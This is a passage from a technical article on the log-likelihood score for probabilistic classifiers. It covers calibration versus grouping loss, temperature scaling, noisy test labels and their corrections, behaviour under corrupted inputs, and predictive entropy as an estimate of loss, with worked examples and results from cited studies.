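| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9999, 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.298 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.509 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.509 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.509 |

A model that always forecasts the base rate, 0.7, has an ECE of zero, but a doctor can't use it to tell which patients are at greater risk. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example where half the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is also zero, but 0.368 of the 0.693 nats in its expected negative log-likelihood are grouping loss.

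The third row shows that ECE and the miscalibration term in NLL can also disagree. Forecasting 0.9999 when the true probability is 0.9 is an absolute error of only 0.1, and it affects half the patients, so ECE is 0.05. But the forecast gives a probability of 0.0001 to an outcome that occurs one time in ten, which NLL penalises severely.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) lists further problems with ECE. The estimate is biased, the bias can vary in size between models, and ECE ignores every probability except the largest in each prediction. The paper also points out that a model that always predicts uniform probabilities minimises ECE, which is true when the classes are equally common.

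These differences show up in real networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues) tests several calibration methods on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One method, histogram binning, replaces all the probabilities in a bin with a single value. It cut the ECE from 10.37% to 2.68%, but the test NLL rose from 1.013 to 1.216 and the error rate from 26.45% to 34.78%. Judged by ECE alone, this would have counted as an improvement. Merging forecasts discards distinctions between cases, so part of the rise in NLL was probably grouping loss.

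### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration without merging distinct predictions. An engineer freezes the trained network, stores its logits for the held-out data, divides them by each of several candidate temperatures $T$, and computes the average NLL for each temperature. The model then uses the temperature with the lowest NLL for every new input.

With two labels, a forecast of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln 9 = 2.197$, and the correct group frequency of 0.7 to a gap of 0.847. The clinic's best temperature is therefore $2.197/0.847 = 2.59$, which turns every 0.9 into 0.7 and lowers the NLL from 0.765 to 0.611. Accuracy stays at 70% because it depends only on the sign of the gap, which dividing by $T$ doesn't change. The grouping loss also stays the same, because patients who had the same forecast still do, and those who had different forecasts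 still have different ones.

The best temperature also brings NLL and predictive entropy together. For logits $z$,

$$-\ln q_y = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/T} - \frac{z_y}{T}, \qquad H(q) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/T} - \sum_k q_k \frac{z_k}{T}.$$

At the temperature that minimises NLL, the derivative with respect to $T$ is zero, so the average logit of the true label equals the average of $\sum_k q_k z_k$. NLL and predictive entropy differ only in these terms, so their means are equal on the held-out data, as Guo and colleagues note. Before scaling, the clinic's model has a mean entropy of 0.325 and a mean NLL of 0.765. Afterwards both are 0.611. The equality need not hold for any single input, and it can fail even on average when the inputs shift.

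A single temperature can't repair every kind of miscalibration. If a model is overconfident about some inputs and underconfident about others, any temperature that helps one group hurts the other. Still, for a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and the test NLL from 1.498 to 1.044, with the error rate unchanged at 27.83%. At least 0.45 of the original 1.498 nats were therefore miscalibration that one parameter could remove. More flexible corrections can overfit. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, raised the same network's ECE to 25.49% and its NLL to 2.564.

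### Accuracy and likelihood moving apart

That ResNet became overconfident during training. In a related run, with a variant of the same network, Guo and colleagues tracked test error and test NLL. Both fell sharply at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the learning rate dropped. Test NLL then began to rise, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. In their explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training NLL by becoming more confident. It is still wrong fairly often on new data, and the extra confidence increases the NLL on those mistakes.

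The paper dates from 2017, and its networks are no longer representative. It found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, but later studies emphasise that calibration varies a lot with architecture and training choices. Whatever the network, NLL can get worse while a model gets better at telling classes apart, if miscalibration grows faster than refinement error shrinks.

This creates a problem for comparing models. In the table, the forecaster that uses the temperature readings but is very overconfident (0.9999, 0.5) has an NLL of 0.807, worse than the 0.765 of the one that ignores them. Temperature scaling, fitted separately to each forecaster, reverses the order, giving 0.509 for the first and 0.611 for the second. Bröcker calls one forecast sufficient for another if the first can be used to reproduce the second's statistical behaviour, with added randomness if necessary.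 A sufficient forecast always has at least as much resolution as the other, but he warns that it can still score worse if it is unreliable, as happens here.

Ashukha and colleagues found that temperature scaling reversed the ranking of two methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first was deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several independently trained networks. The second was the same ensembles with test-time augmentation, which also averages over altered copies of each image. Augmentation made the likelihood worse when the ensembles were not temperature-scaled and better when they were. They also report that many of the apparent advantages of Bayesian networks over conventional ones became much smaller once every method had its best temperature.

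Averaging calibrated models need not give a calibrated result, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out. Suppose infected and healthy patients are equally common, and two models each rely on a different test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each model forecasts 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated, with an expected NLL of 0.500. When both forecast 0.8, the true probability is 0.94, but their average is still 0.8. Averaging improves the expected NLL to 0.429, but 0.055 of that is miscalibration. A temperature of 0.5 would remove this miscalibration and lower the NLL to 0.374. A similar effect may partly explain why augmentation looked harmful before scaling.

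Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing likelihoods only at the best temperature, and call the result the calibrated log-likelihood. To avoid tuning and testing on the same images, they fit the temperature on one half of the test set and score the other, then average over five random splits. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* similarly uses temperature scaling to remove a confounder when comparing calibration across models. This seems right when users will recalibrate anyway. But if people will use the model as it comes, its raw NLL is the relevant one, because its overconfidence will affect them. The calibrated score's correlation with accuracy was also above 0.95 in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, compared with above 0.86 for the raw score, so it may add less information than its name suggests.

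### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

If engineers can easily correct miscalibration after training, they might do better to ignore it during training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea by defining the two parts of the loss differently. Refinement error is the lowest expected loss achievable by applying a function to the model's output probabilities. Calibration error is the amount by which the best such function reduces the loss. Both can therefore be estimated by fitting a function of this kind and comparing the loss before and after.

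They tracked calibration error and refinement error for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the two reached their minimums at different epochs. Early stopping, the usual practice, keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation loss, which in this case minimized neither error. They propose applying temperature scaling after every epoch and keeping the scaled model with the lowest validation loss. Before scaling, that model may have a higher loss than the one early stopping would keep.

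Their theoretical example, a two-class logistic model with Gaussian inputs, shows why the two errors can vary separately. The direction of the model's weight vector determines how well it distinguishes the classes, and the vector's length determines how confident it is. Training does not guarantee that the length is right for the direction, but rescaling can correct it afterwards (for balanced, centred classes, temperature scaling alone is enough).

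The image experiments covered two architectures, each trained ten times on each of three datasets. Stopping on the scaled loss gave a lower test NLL than stopping on the raw loss, even when both final models received temperature scaling. It also gave low NLL more consistently than stopping on accuracy. Further experiments covered gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. Stopping on the scaled loss helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 samples, but the results on small or easy datasets were noisier and unclear. The evidence supports it as a sensible default for larger datasets. The scaled loss is an imperfect estimate of refinement error, however, because it includes any miscalibration that a single temperature can't fix.

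Grouping loss is harder to measure than refinement because it requires the true probability for each input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a high-capacity reference model as a stand-in when one is available, though its errors would affect the estimate. They add that recalibration can reduce only miscalibration, that reducing grouping loss requires a forecast that retains more of the information in the inputs, and that the irreducible part falls only with richer features or better data. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) repeats earlier advice that reducing grouping loss means training a new model.

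### Higher likelihood and other goals

People also use NLL as a proxy for goals that aren't part of the score. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) examines two such uses of test log-likelihood, which is NLL with the sign reversed.

A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a distribution over a model's parameters given the data. Exact posteriors often take too much computation, so researchers use approximations and often prefer the one with the best test likelihood. Deshpande and colleagues simulated 100 points in which the noise varied with the input, then fitted a straight line that assumed constant noise. Under the exact posterior, the slope had a 95% probability of lying between 0.63 and 1.07. They then artificially widened a very accurate approximation. This moved it away from the exact posterior but improved the test likelihood, because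 the wider predictions covered more of the scattered data. Under the approximation with the best likelihood, the 95% interval for the slope ran from $-0.29$ to 1.99, so an analyst who relied on it could no longer rule out a slope of zero.

With only ten data points, some approximations had better test likelihoods than the exact posterior even though the model, including its noise model, was correctly specified. NLL measures how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data. With little data, even the exact posterior's predictions can be some way from that process, and a wrong approximation may happen to be closer.

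The other use concerns point predictions. Deshpande and colleagues generated data around a straight line with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model had the correct line but assumed Gaussian noise, while the other had the correct kind of noise but a line with its intercept fixed at the wrong value. They fitted both to 100,000 points and tested them on 395,000 more:

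| Model | Test NLL | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct line, wrong noise | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, correct noise | 1.389 | 1.025 |

The second model has a better NLL even though its point predictions are worse. The entropy of the true noise is 1.347 nats, so the wrong noise shape added 0.073 nats to the NLL and the wrong line added only 0.042. With this much data, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

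NLL in regression always mixes these two kinds of error. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) gives the example of Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network at prediction time. The method matched or beat competing methods in log-likelihood on all ten test datasets, but it also had a lower squared error on nine of them. Its better likelihood could therefore have come from better point predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

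NLL is still strictly proper in these cases. In the Laplace example, the model with the lower NLL was closer to the true distribution in the Kullback–Leibler sense, and Deshpande and colleagues accept that test likelihood may be a compelling measure when prediction is the goal. They advise stating the goal first and then choosing a score that measures it, such as squared error for someone who needs accurate means. Someone who needs an accurate posterior has to check it in other ways, for example on simpler models where the exact posterior is known.

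## The score under noisy labels and corrupted inputs

When a test set has some wrong labels, negative log-likelihood still has a single best forecast, but that forecast gives the probabilities of the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. With corrupted inputs, the labels are correct, but the model gives probabilities that suited cleaner data.

### Recorded labels and correct labels

Suppose a test set contains photographs from ten classes. The correct class of each photograph is obvious on careful inspection, but the annotators mislabeled 10% of them, choosing each of the nine wrong classes equally often. One model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.9. Both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.

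| Probability for the correct class | NLL, correct labels | NLL, recorded labels | Brier score, correct labels | Brier score, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0.011 | 0.189 |

The first model is better but scores worse on the recorded labels. On a mislabelled picture, it assigned the recorded label a probability of 1 in 9,000, for a loss of 9.1 nats. The second model assigned it 1 in 90, for a loss of 4.5 nats. With one picture in ten mislabelled, that difference outweighs the first model's small advantage on the other nine.

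Under label noise, NLL is still strictly proper, but its target is the distribution of recorded labels for an input, $\tilde p$. The expected score of a forecast $q$ is $H(\tilde p) + D(\tilde p\,\|\,q)$. In this example, $\tilde p$ gives the correct class 0.9 and each other class 0.011, exactly as the second model does. That model's 0.545 nats is therefore the lowest attainable expected score, and a model that always gave the correct class probability 1 would have an infinite expected score.

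The two models tie on NLL when 2.2% of the labels are wrong, and their ranking reverses above that rate. On the Brier score they tie at about 5%, and even at 10% the better model trails by only 0.011.

The same thing happens in training. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that a flexible model trained with a strictly proper loss comes to approximate the distribution of noisy labels. For a broad class of noise, this distorts the model's probabilities but does not reduce its accuracy in the limit of unlimited data. In the ten-class example, uniform flips turn a true probability $p_k$ into $0.011 + 0.889\,p_k$, which moves every probability towards 0.1 but keeps them in the same order. A model that learned this noisy distribution exactly would still predict the right class for pictures whose class is obvious, but its predictive entropy on them would be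 0.545 nats.

Recalibration on noisy labels has a similar effect. Suppose a model gives its top class a probability of 0.999 and is right 999 times in 1,000. If an engineer fits a temperature to held-out data with 10% uniform label noise, the fitted temperature will be about 2.1, and the model's confidence will drop to 0.9.

Accuracy holds up under label noise only if the wrong labels are scattered. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, simulated DNA sequences in six classes and swapped the training labels for half of the sequences in two of the classes. A sequence from either class was then equally likely to carry either label, so the best forecast gives each label a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.693 nats. In their tests, the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks (which learn a distribution over each weight)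 identified the two corrupted classes, while those of deep ensembles were less specific to these classes. Saran et al. measured an ensemble's uncertainty by the spread between its members' predictions, which can stay small if every member learns the same even split.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events have the same weakness, since someone has to decide afterwards what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyses questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and whose recorded answers are wrong at a constant rate $\eta$. A forecaster who always reports the true probability then has an expected NLL of $0.5 + \eta$, which is 0.600 when 10% of the answers are wrong. Clamping the forecasts to between 0.1 and 0.9 lowers this to 0.585, and the lowest attainable value is 0.578. Clamping forecasts is different from capping the penalty, which makes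 a score improper. The paper acknowledges the counterargument that nearly certain questions may be rare, or less likely to have a wrong answer on record. It doesn't propose a better scoring rule, because that would require a model of how the mistakes arise.

### Correcting the score with a noise matrix

Sometimes such a model is available. Let $T_{jk}$ be the probability that annotators record label $k$ when the correct label is $j$. These numbers form a noise matrix, and the recorded labels follow $\tilde p_k = \sum_j p_j T_{jk}$. An evaluator can pass the forecast through the same matrix before scoring it:

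$$-\ln \sum_j q_j\, T_{jy}$$

where $y$ is the recorded label. Because NLL is strictly proper for recorded labels, the expected score is lowest when the transformed forecast equals $\tilde p$. If the matrix is invertible, this happens only when $q = p$, so the correct probabilities are again the unique best forecast. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2017) used this idea to train networks in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, and researchers call it forward correction.

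In the ten-class example, the matrix turns 0.999 into 0.899 and 0.9 into 0.811. The corrected scores are 0.545 and 0.575, so the better model is ahead again, but by only 0.030 nats, compared with 0.104 on correct labels. The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information lost to the wrong labels.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) instead leaves the forecast alone and changes the score, so that its expected value on noisy labels equals that of the ordinary score on correct ones. In the ten-class example, the new score is 1.125 times the NLL for the recorded label minus 0.0125 times the sum of the NLLs for all ten labels. The 0.999 model gets $-1.02$ on a correctly labelled picture and 9.22 on a mislabelled one. Its average over the noisy labels is 0.001, the same as its ordinary score on correct labels.

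Individual surrogate scores vary a lot. The average gap between the two models exceeds twice its standard error after about 930 pictures with the surrogate score, but after only about 210 with forward correction. Forward correction therefore seems better for ranking these models, and the surrogate score better for estimating what a model would have scored on correct labels.

Both methods depend on the matrix. If an evaluator assumes that 5% of the labels are wrong when the real figure is 10%, forward correction gives the 0.999 model a score of 0.564 and the 0.9 model 0.554, so the ranking is still wrong. The best forecast for an obvious picture is then 0.947, which means the score rewards hedging. Assuming 20% rewards overconfidence instead. No transformed forecast can then exceed 0.8, although the labels are right 90% of the time, so claiming certainty gets the best score even for a picture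 whose correct class has a probability of only 0.9.

The same requirement comes up in conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects its scores for uniformly noisy validation labels, and notes that the user must know the noise level or estimate it from the noisy data. Estimating it requires a further assumption, because records in which one cat picture in ten is labeled "dog" could come from careless annotators or from pictures that are hard to tell apart. A single matrix also assumes that mistakes depend only on the correct class, but annotators presumably make more mistakes on difficult pictures.

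### Mistakes and ambiguity in test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how common wrong labels are in ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked crowdworkers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

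A label error rate of 3.3% would be enough to reverse the ranking in the ten-class example, but real mistakes are probably less damaging than uniform ones. Annotators are more likely to confuse two breeds of dog than a dog and a teapot, and a good model will usually have given the other breed some probability. Suppose that 6% of the labels in a 1,000-class test set are wrong and that a forecaster knows the correct class of every picture. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the lowest attainable NLL is 0.64 nats. If each class is only ever mislabeled as one similar class, it is 0.23 nats. Either floor is high enough to matter when comparing strong models whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a nat.

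Correcting the labels helps only if each picture has one right answer that people can see. Some don't, and for those a single label discards information. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, lets evaluators score a forecast against the spread of human answers:

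$$-\sum_k h_k \ln q_k$$

where $h_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$. Suppose 30 of 50 people call a blurry picture a cat and 20 call it a dog. A forecast of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog scores 0.673 nats, the lowest possible, while a forecast of 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.848.

If the test set records only "cat", the second forecast scores better, at 0.010 against 0.511. It would not have this advantage on average if each recorded label were one randomly chosen person's answer, because pictures like this one would then be labelled "dog" 40% of the time. But if the label is the majority's choice, every such picture is labelled "cat", and the best forecast is "cat" with certainty. Majority voting can therefore remove labelling mistakes but also reward overconfidence about ambiguous pictures.

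Human judgements contain mistakes too. If 49 people call a sharp picture a cat and one presses the button for "truck" by accident, the formula treats the slip as a real 2% chance of a truck. A second look would correct the slip, but it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity of a blurry picture. Slips should also be scattered across all the pictures and wrong labels, while ambiguity concentrates on particular pictures and a few plausible labels. An evaluator can use this pattern to separate the two, but only if each picture has many judgements rather than one label. Even a full distribution of careful judgements describes what people see, which may differ from how often such pictures really show cats. This difference matters if the forecast is about the animal itself.

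### The right forecast for a degraded input

An ideal forecaster becomes less certain as noise degrades the input. Once the noise has erased the input completely, the forecaster predicts the overall class frequencies.

A small example shows how far an ordinary model can depart from this. A sensor reads $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two classes are equally common. For a reading $x$, the correct logit gap between the classes is $2x/\sigma^2$. A model trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ learns a gap of $8x$ and still uses it when the sensor gets noisier. The ideal forecaster in the table is given the new noise level.

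| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy of both | Ideal NLL | Trained model's NLL | Trained model's mean predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.356 | 0.716 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 0.582 | 3.20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 59.9% | 0.663 | 9.18 | 0.04 |

The trained model and the ideal one always have the same accuracy because both predict from the sign of the reading. As the noise grows, the ideal NLL rises towards 0.693, the entropy of a fair coin. The trained model's NLL passes that level when the noise has only doubled, then gets much worse because strong noise produces extreme readings, which the model treats as strong evidence. For the same reason, its predictive entropy rises only slightly and then falls below its starting value, even though its forecasts keep getting worse.

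Temperature scaling would fully correct this model, but the right temperature depends on the noise. It is 1 at the training level, 4 when $\sigma = 1$, 16 when $\sigma = 2$ and 64 when $\sigma = 4$. Fitting the temperature on clean data gives 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

The entropy of the class frequencies is a useful reference point for real datasets too, because a model can achieve this score by ignoring the input and always predicting those frequencies. In Bröcker's decomposition, a score above this entropy means that miscalibration adds more to the score than distinguishing cases removes. The model is then confidently wrong often enough that its user would get a lower NLL from the base rates. For ten equally common classes the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats, and for 1,000 it is 6.908.

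### The 2019 corruption benchmark

In the best-known test of this kind, Ovadia and colleagues used 80 corrupted versions of each image test set and a dataset from the advertising company Criteo. The Criteo dataset has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether someone clicks on an advertisement. To simulate categories that appear and disappear over time, they randomly replaced the values of categorical features, increasing the probability of replacement in steps.

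They fitted temperatures only on clean validation data, and their ensembles averaged ten networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the NLL over all corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 / 2.356 | 2.912 / 4.305 | 0.788 / 0.986 |
| Temperature-scaled | 0.871 / 1.685 | 2.837 / 4.186 | 0.829 / 1.047 |
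| Ensemble | 0.653 / 1.543 | 2.446 / 3.661 | 0.552 / 0.608 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.771 / 1.684 | 3.046 / 4.567 | 0.577 / 0.624 |
| Entropy of class frequencies | 2.303 | 6.908 | about 0.56 |

(The original CIFAR-10 table prints its NLL quartiles in reverse order, with 2.356 as the 25th percentile and 0.578 as the 75th. The medians are unaffected.)

On roughly a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, the single network did worse than a forecast of 10% for every class. On Criteo, about a quarter of the examples are positive, so a constant forecast of 25% would score about 0.56. The single network's median was 0.788, and even its lower quartile, 0.581, was worse than the constant forecast. At the median, only the ensemble beat that forecast, and only narrowly. On ImageNet, every method in the table did much better than a uniform forecast, although that is an easy standard with 1,000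 classes.

Temperature scaling helped considerably on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet, and it worsened the results on Criteo. A likely explanation is that the Criteo network was slightly underconfident on clean data. The fitted temperature would then have been below 1, which makes every forecast more extreme, and this would have worsened the score on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues' breakdown of the Brier score on Criteo is consistent with this, since worse calibration accounted for most of the deterioration.

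Ensembles had the lowest NLL in all three columns, partly because $-\ln$ is convex. For any input, this means the NLL of an averaged probability is never higher than the average NLL of the members. Suppose two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. Their average NLL is 3.51 nats, but the NLL of their averaged probability, 0.45, is 0.80. If both had given 0.001, averaging would not have helped. An ensemble therefore protects against errors that its members don't share. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the gain came from the first five members.

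NLL can depend heavily on a few confident misses, but the deterioration under shift is more than an artefact of the logarithm, because it also appears in a measure without that property. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, reanalysed the same image predictions. For each image they took the smallest set of labels whose probabilities added up to at least 95%, then measured coverage, which is how often the set contained the right label. A miss counts the same whether the model gave the right label a probability of 0.01 or one in a billion. On handwritten digits rotated by 15 degrees, all seven methods still reached 95% coverage, but coverage fell as the rotation increased. Most methods barely widened their sets at 15 degrees. The exception was stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns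 a distribution over the weights, whose sets grew to more than two labels on average.

### Newer networks under shift

Those networks are now far from current. Şuteu and Şerban provide the closest recent counterpart for NLL. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, tested vision transformers that had already learned from a larger image collection. They used ensembles of four and averaged the results over 15 types of corruption at each of five severities:

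| Test images | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mildest corruption | 1.043 | 0.923 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, strongest corruption | 3.190 | 2.833 | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, mildest corruption | 0.643 | 0.522 | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100, strongest corruption | 2.195 | 1.861 | 23.6% | 17.1% |

The ensemble still has the lower NLL in every row, as in 2019. On ImageNet, its ECE stayed below 2% while its NLL tripled and its accuracy fell from 76% to 44%. Most of the increase in NLL probably reflects lost information rather than overconfidence, though ECE measures calibration only for the top label. A rise in NLL under corruption therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become miscalibrated. On CIFAR-100, however, the same kind of ensemble became badly overconfident.

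The ranking of methods by NLL can also change with corruption severity, so a comparison on clean or nearly clean images may not identify the best method for heavy corruption. Şuteu and Şerban included a lightweight ensemble whose members share one frozen network and differ only in small added components. Its NLL was higher than the full ensemble's on mildly corrupted CIFAR-100 images (0.580 against 0.522) but lower on the most corrupted ones (1.757 against 1.861). It was less accurate on the most corrupted images, but had the lower NLL because its ECE was only 3.4%.

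*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found a similar split between accuracy and calibration in models that label every pixel of a street scene. On corrupted images, ensembles improved accuracy but did not reliably correct miscalibration, and the result depended on how the members' outputs were combined.

Corruption can improve a classifier's calibration if the classifier is underconfident on clean inputs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for instance, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%. As corruption increased, calibration got worse in the older networks and better in the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy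 in both groups, but in the newer networks this first offsets the initial underconfidence.

At least when ECE is the measure, their finding qualifies the 2019 conclusion that uncertainty estimates get worse for every method as shift increases. The forecasts did not necessarily become more useful, because accuracy still fell, and ECE can improve when two errors cancel even as a model gets worse at telling classes apart. The pattern also did not hold when Hekler and colleagues retrained these architectures on images of skin lesions and corrupted the test images. Calibration error again rose with classification error, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the difference to training, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar images.

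Temperature scaling does no better with these networks. For an underconfident model, the temperature fitted on clean data is below 1, so scaling removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. It raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at severity level 4 and by 3.4 at level 5, compared with no scaling. Scaling helped ConvNeXt on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, a mild shift, but not on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

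*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports related results for models that classify satellite images, with clouds as the corruption. Temperatures fitted on clear images left the calibration error on shifted images essentially unchanged, and ensembles helped only partly. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling had begun to increase ECE by the fourth severity level but was still lowering NLL at the fifth, so whether it appeared to help depended on which measure was reported.

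Results from synthetic corruption may not hold for the changes that occur in real use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a different mammography scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue samples or photographs from a different region. They measured calibration rather than NLL. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever calibration method they used with it, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) gave the best results overall. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average.

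Adding a small number of unrelated images (here, photographs of textures) to the calibration data was the most effective step for single models, but it worsened the trade-off between familiar and shifted data for ensembles. Methods designed specifically for calibration under shift did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. This tradeoff can be large. In the sensor example, the temperature of 16 that is right for $\sigma = 2$ lowers the model's NLL at that noise level from 3.20 to 0.582, but raises it from 0.060 to 0.481 at the original noise level. No single fixed temperature suits both conditions, so choosing one requires estimating how often each will occur.

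## Predictive entropy as a signal that needs no labels

Computing NLL on shifted inputs requires labels, but predictive entropy, the Shannon entropy $H(q)$ of the forecast $q$, can be computed from the forecast alone. It estimates the model's expected NLL by assuming that the forecast is correct. Expected NLL is $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the true distribution, and when $p$ equals $q$, the divergence is zero and only $H(q)$ remains. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) calls this estimate the self-entropy predictor and studies when another method can improve on it.

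### When entropy equals the score

The estimate is right on average if the model is fully calibrated. Take all the cases that received the same forecast $q$, and let $c$ be the distribution of their labels. Their average NLL is $-\sum_k c_k \ln q_k$. Calibration means that $c = q$, which turns the sum into $H(q)$. Averaging over all the forecasts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q_y] = \mathbb{E}[H(q)].$$

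This equality justifies using entropy without labels. If a model is calibrated on the inputs it currently receives, its mean entropy equals its mean NLL.

Calibration guarantees that average predictive entropy equals expected NLL only if it covers every label, not just the most likely one. Suppose a model predicts (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) when the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.01, 0.39). Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but its entropy is 0.720 nats and its expected NLL is 2.112 nats.

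For any single forecast, the gap between expected NLL and entropy is $\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\ln q_k$. In the weather example, where the truth is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gaps are:

| Forecast (dry, rain, snow) | Entropy | Expected NLL | Gap | Excess over the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident: 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.190 | 1.190 | 1.000 | 0.389 |
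| Flat: 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | 1.016 | 0.871 | −0.145 | 0.069 |
| Uniform: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.297 |

The entropy of the overconfident forecast is 1 nat lower than its loss. Of that gap, 0.389 nats is the extra loss from forecasting the wrong probabilities, and the other 0.611 is the amount by which the entropy of the weather exceeds the entropy of the forecast. For the flat forecast, the entropy is higher than the loss.

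The uniform forecast has no gap, yet it is worse than the flat one. Its loss is ln 3 whatever the weather, so its entropy equals its loss exactly but doesn't indicate how good the forecast is. Gollakota and colleagues call such points blind spots. They work with two labels, where the gap on a single case is $(y - p)\,H'(p)$, $p$ is the forecast probability of an event, $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and $H'$ is the slope of the entropy curve. The slope is zero at $p = 1/2$, so a forecaster who always answers 1/2 has no gap whatever the labels are.

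With three or more labels, a non-uniform forecast can also have zero gap between entropy and expected NLL. If the forecast is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the true probabilities are (0.8, 0, 0.2), both are 1.055 nats, because the two labels whose probabilities are wrong have equal probability in the forecast. Forecasting the true probabilities would have given an expected NLL of 0.500 nats.

Even full calibration guarantees only that mean entropy equals mean expected NLL, not that the two match for each input. The clinic model that gives every patient a 0.7 chance of infection is calibrated, and its mean entropy and mean NLL are both 0.611. Its entropy is the same for all patients, but its expected NLL is 0.441 for those with a fever and 0.780 for those without. A method that used patients' temperatures could estimate the losses better and could also produce better forecasts. Gollakota and colleagues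 prove that this link is general for two labels and bounded proper losses. Beating the self-entropy predictor is essentially equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration, which is calibration within subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Their measure of such failures gives little weight to forecasts near a blind spot.

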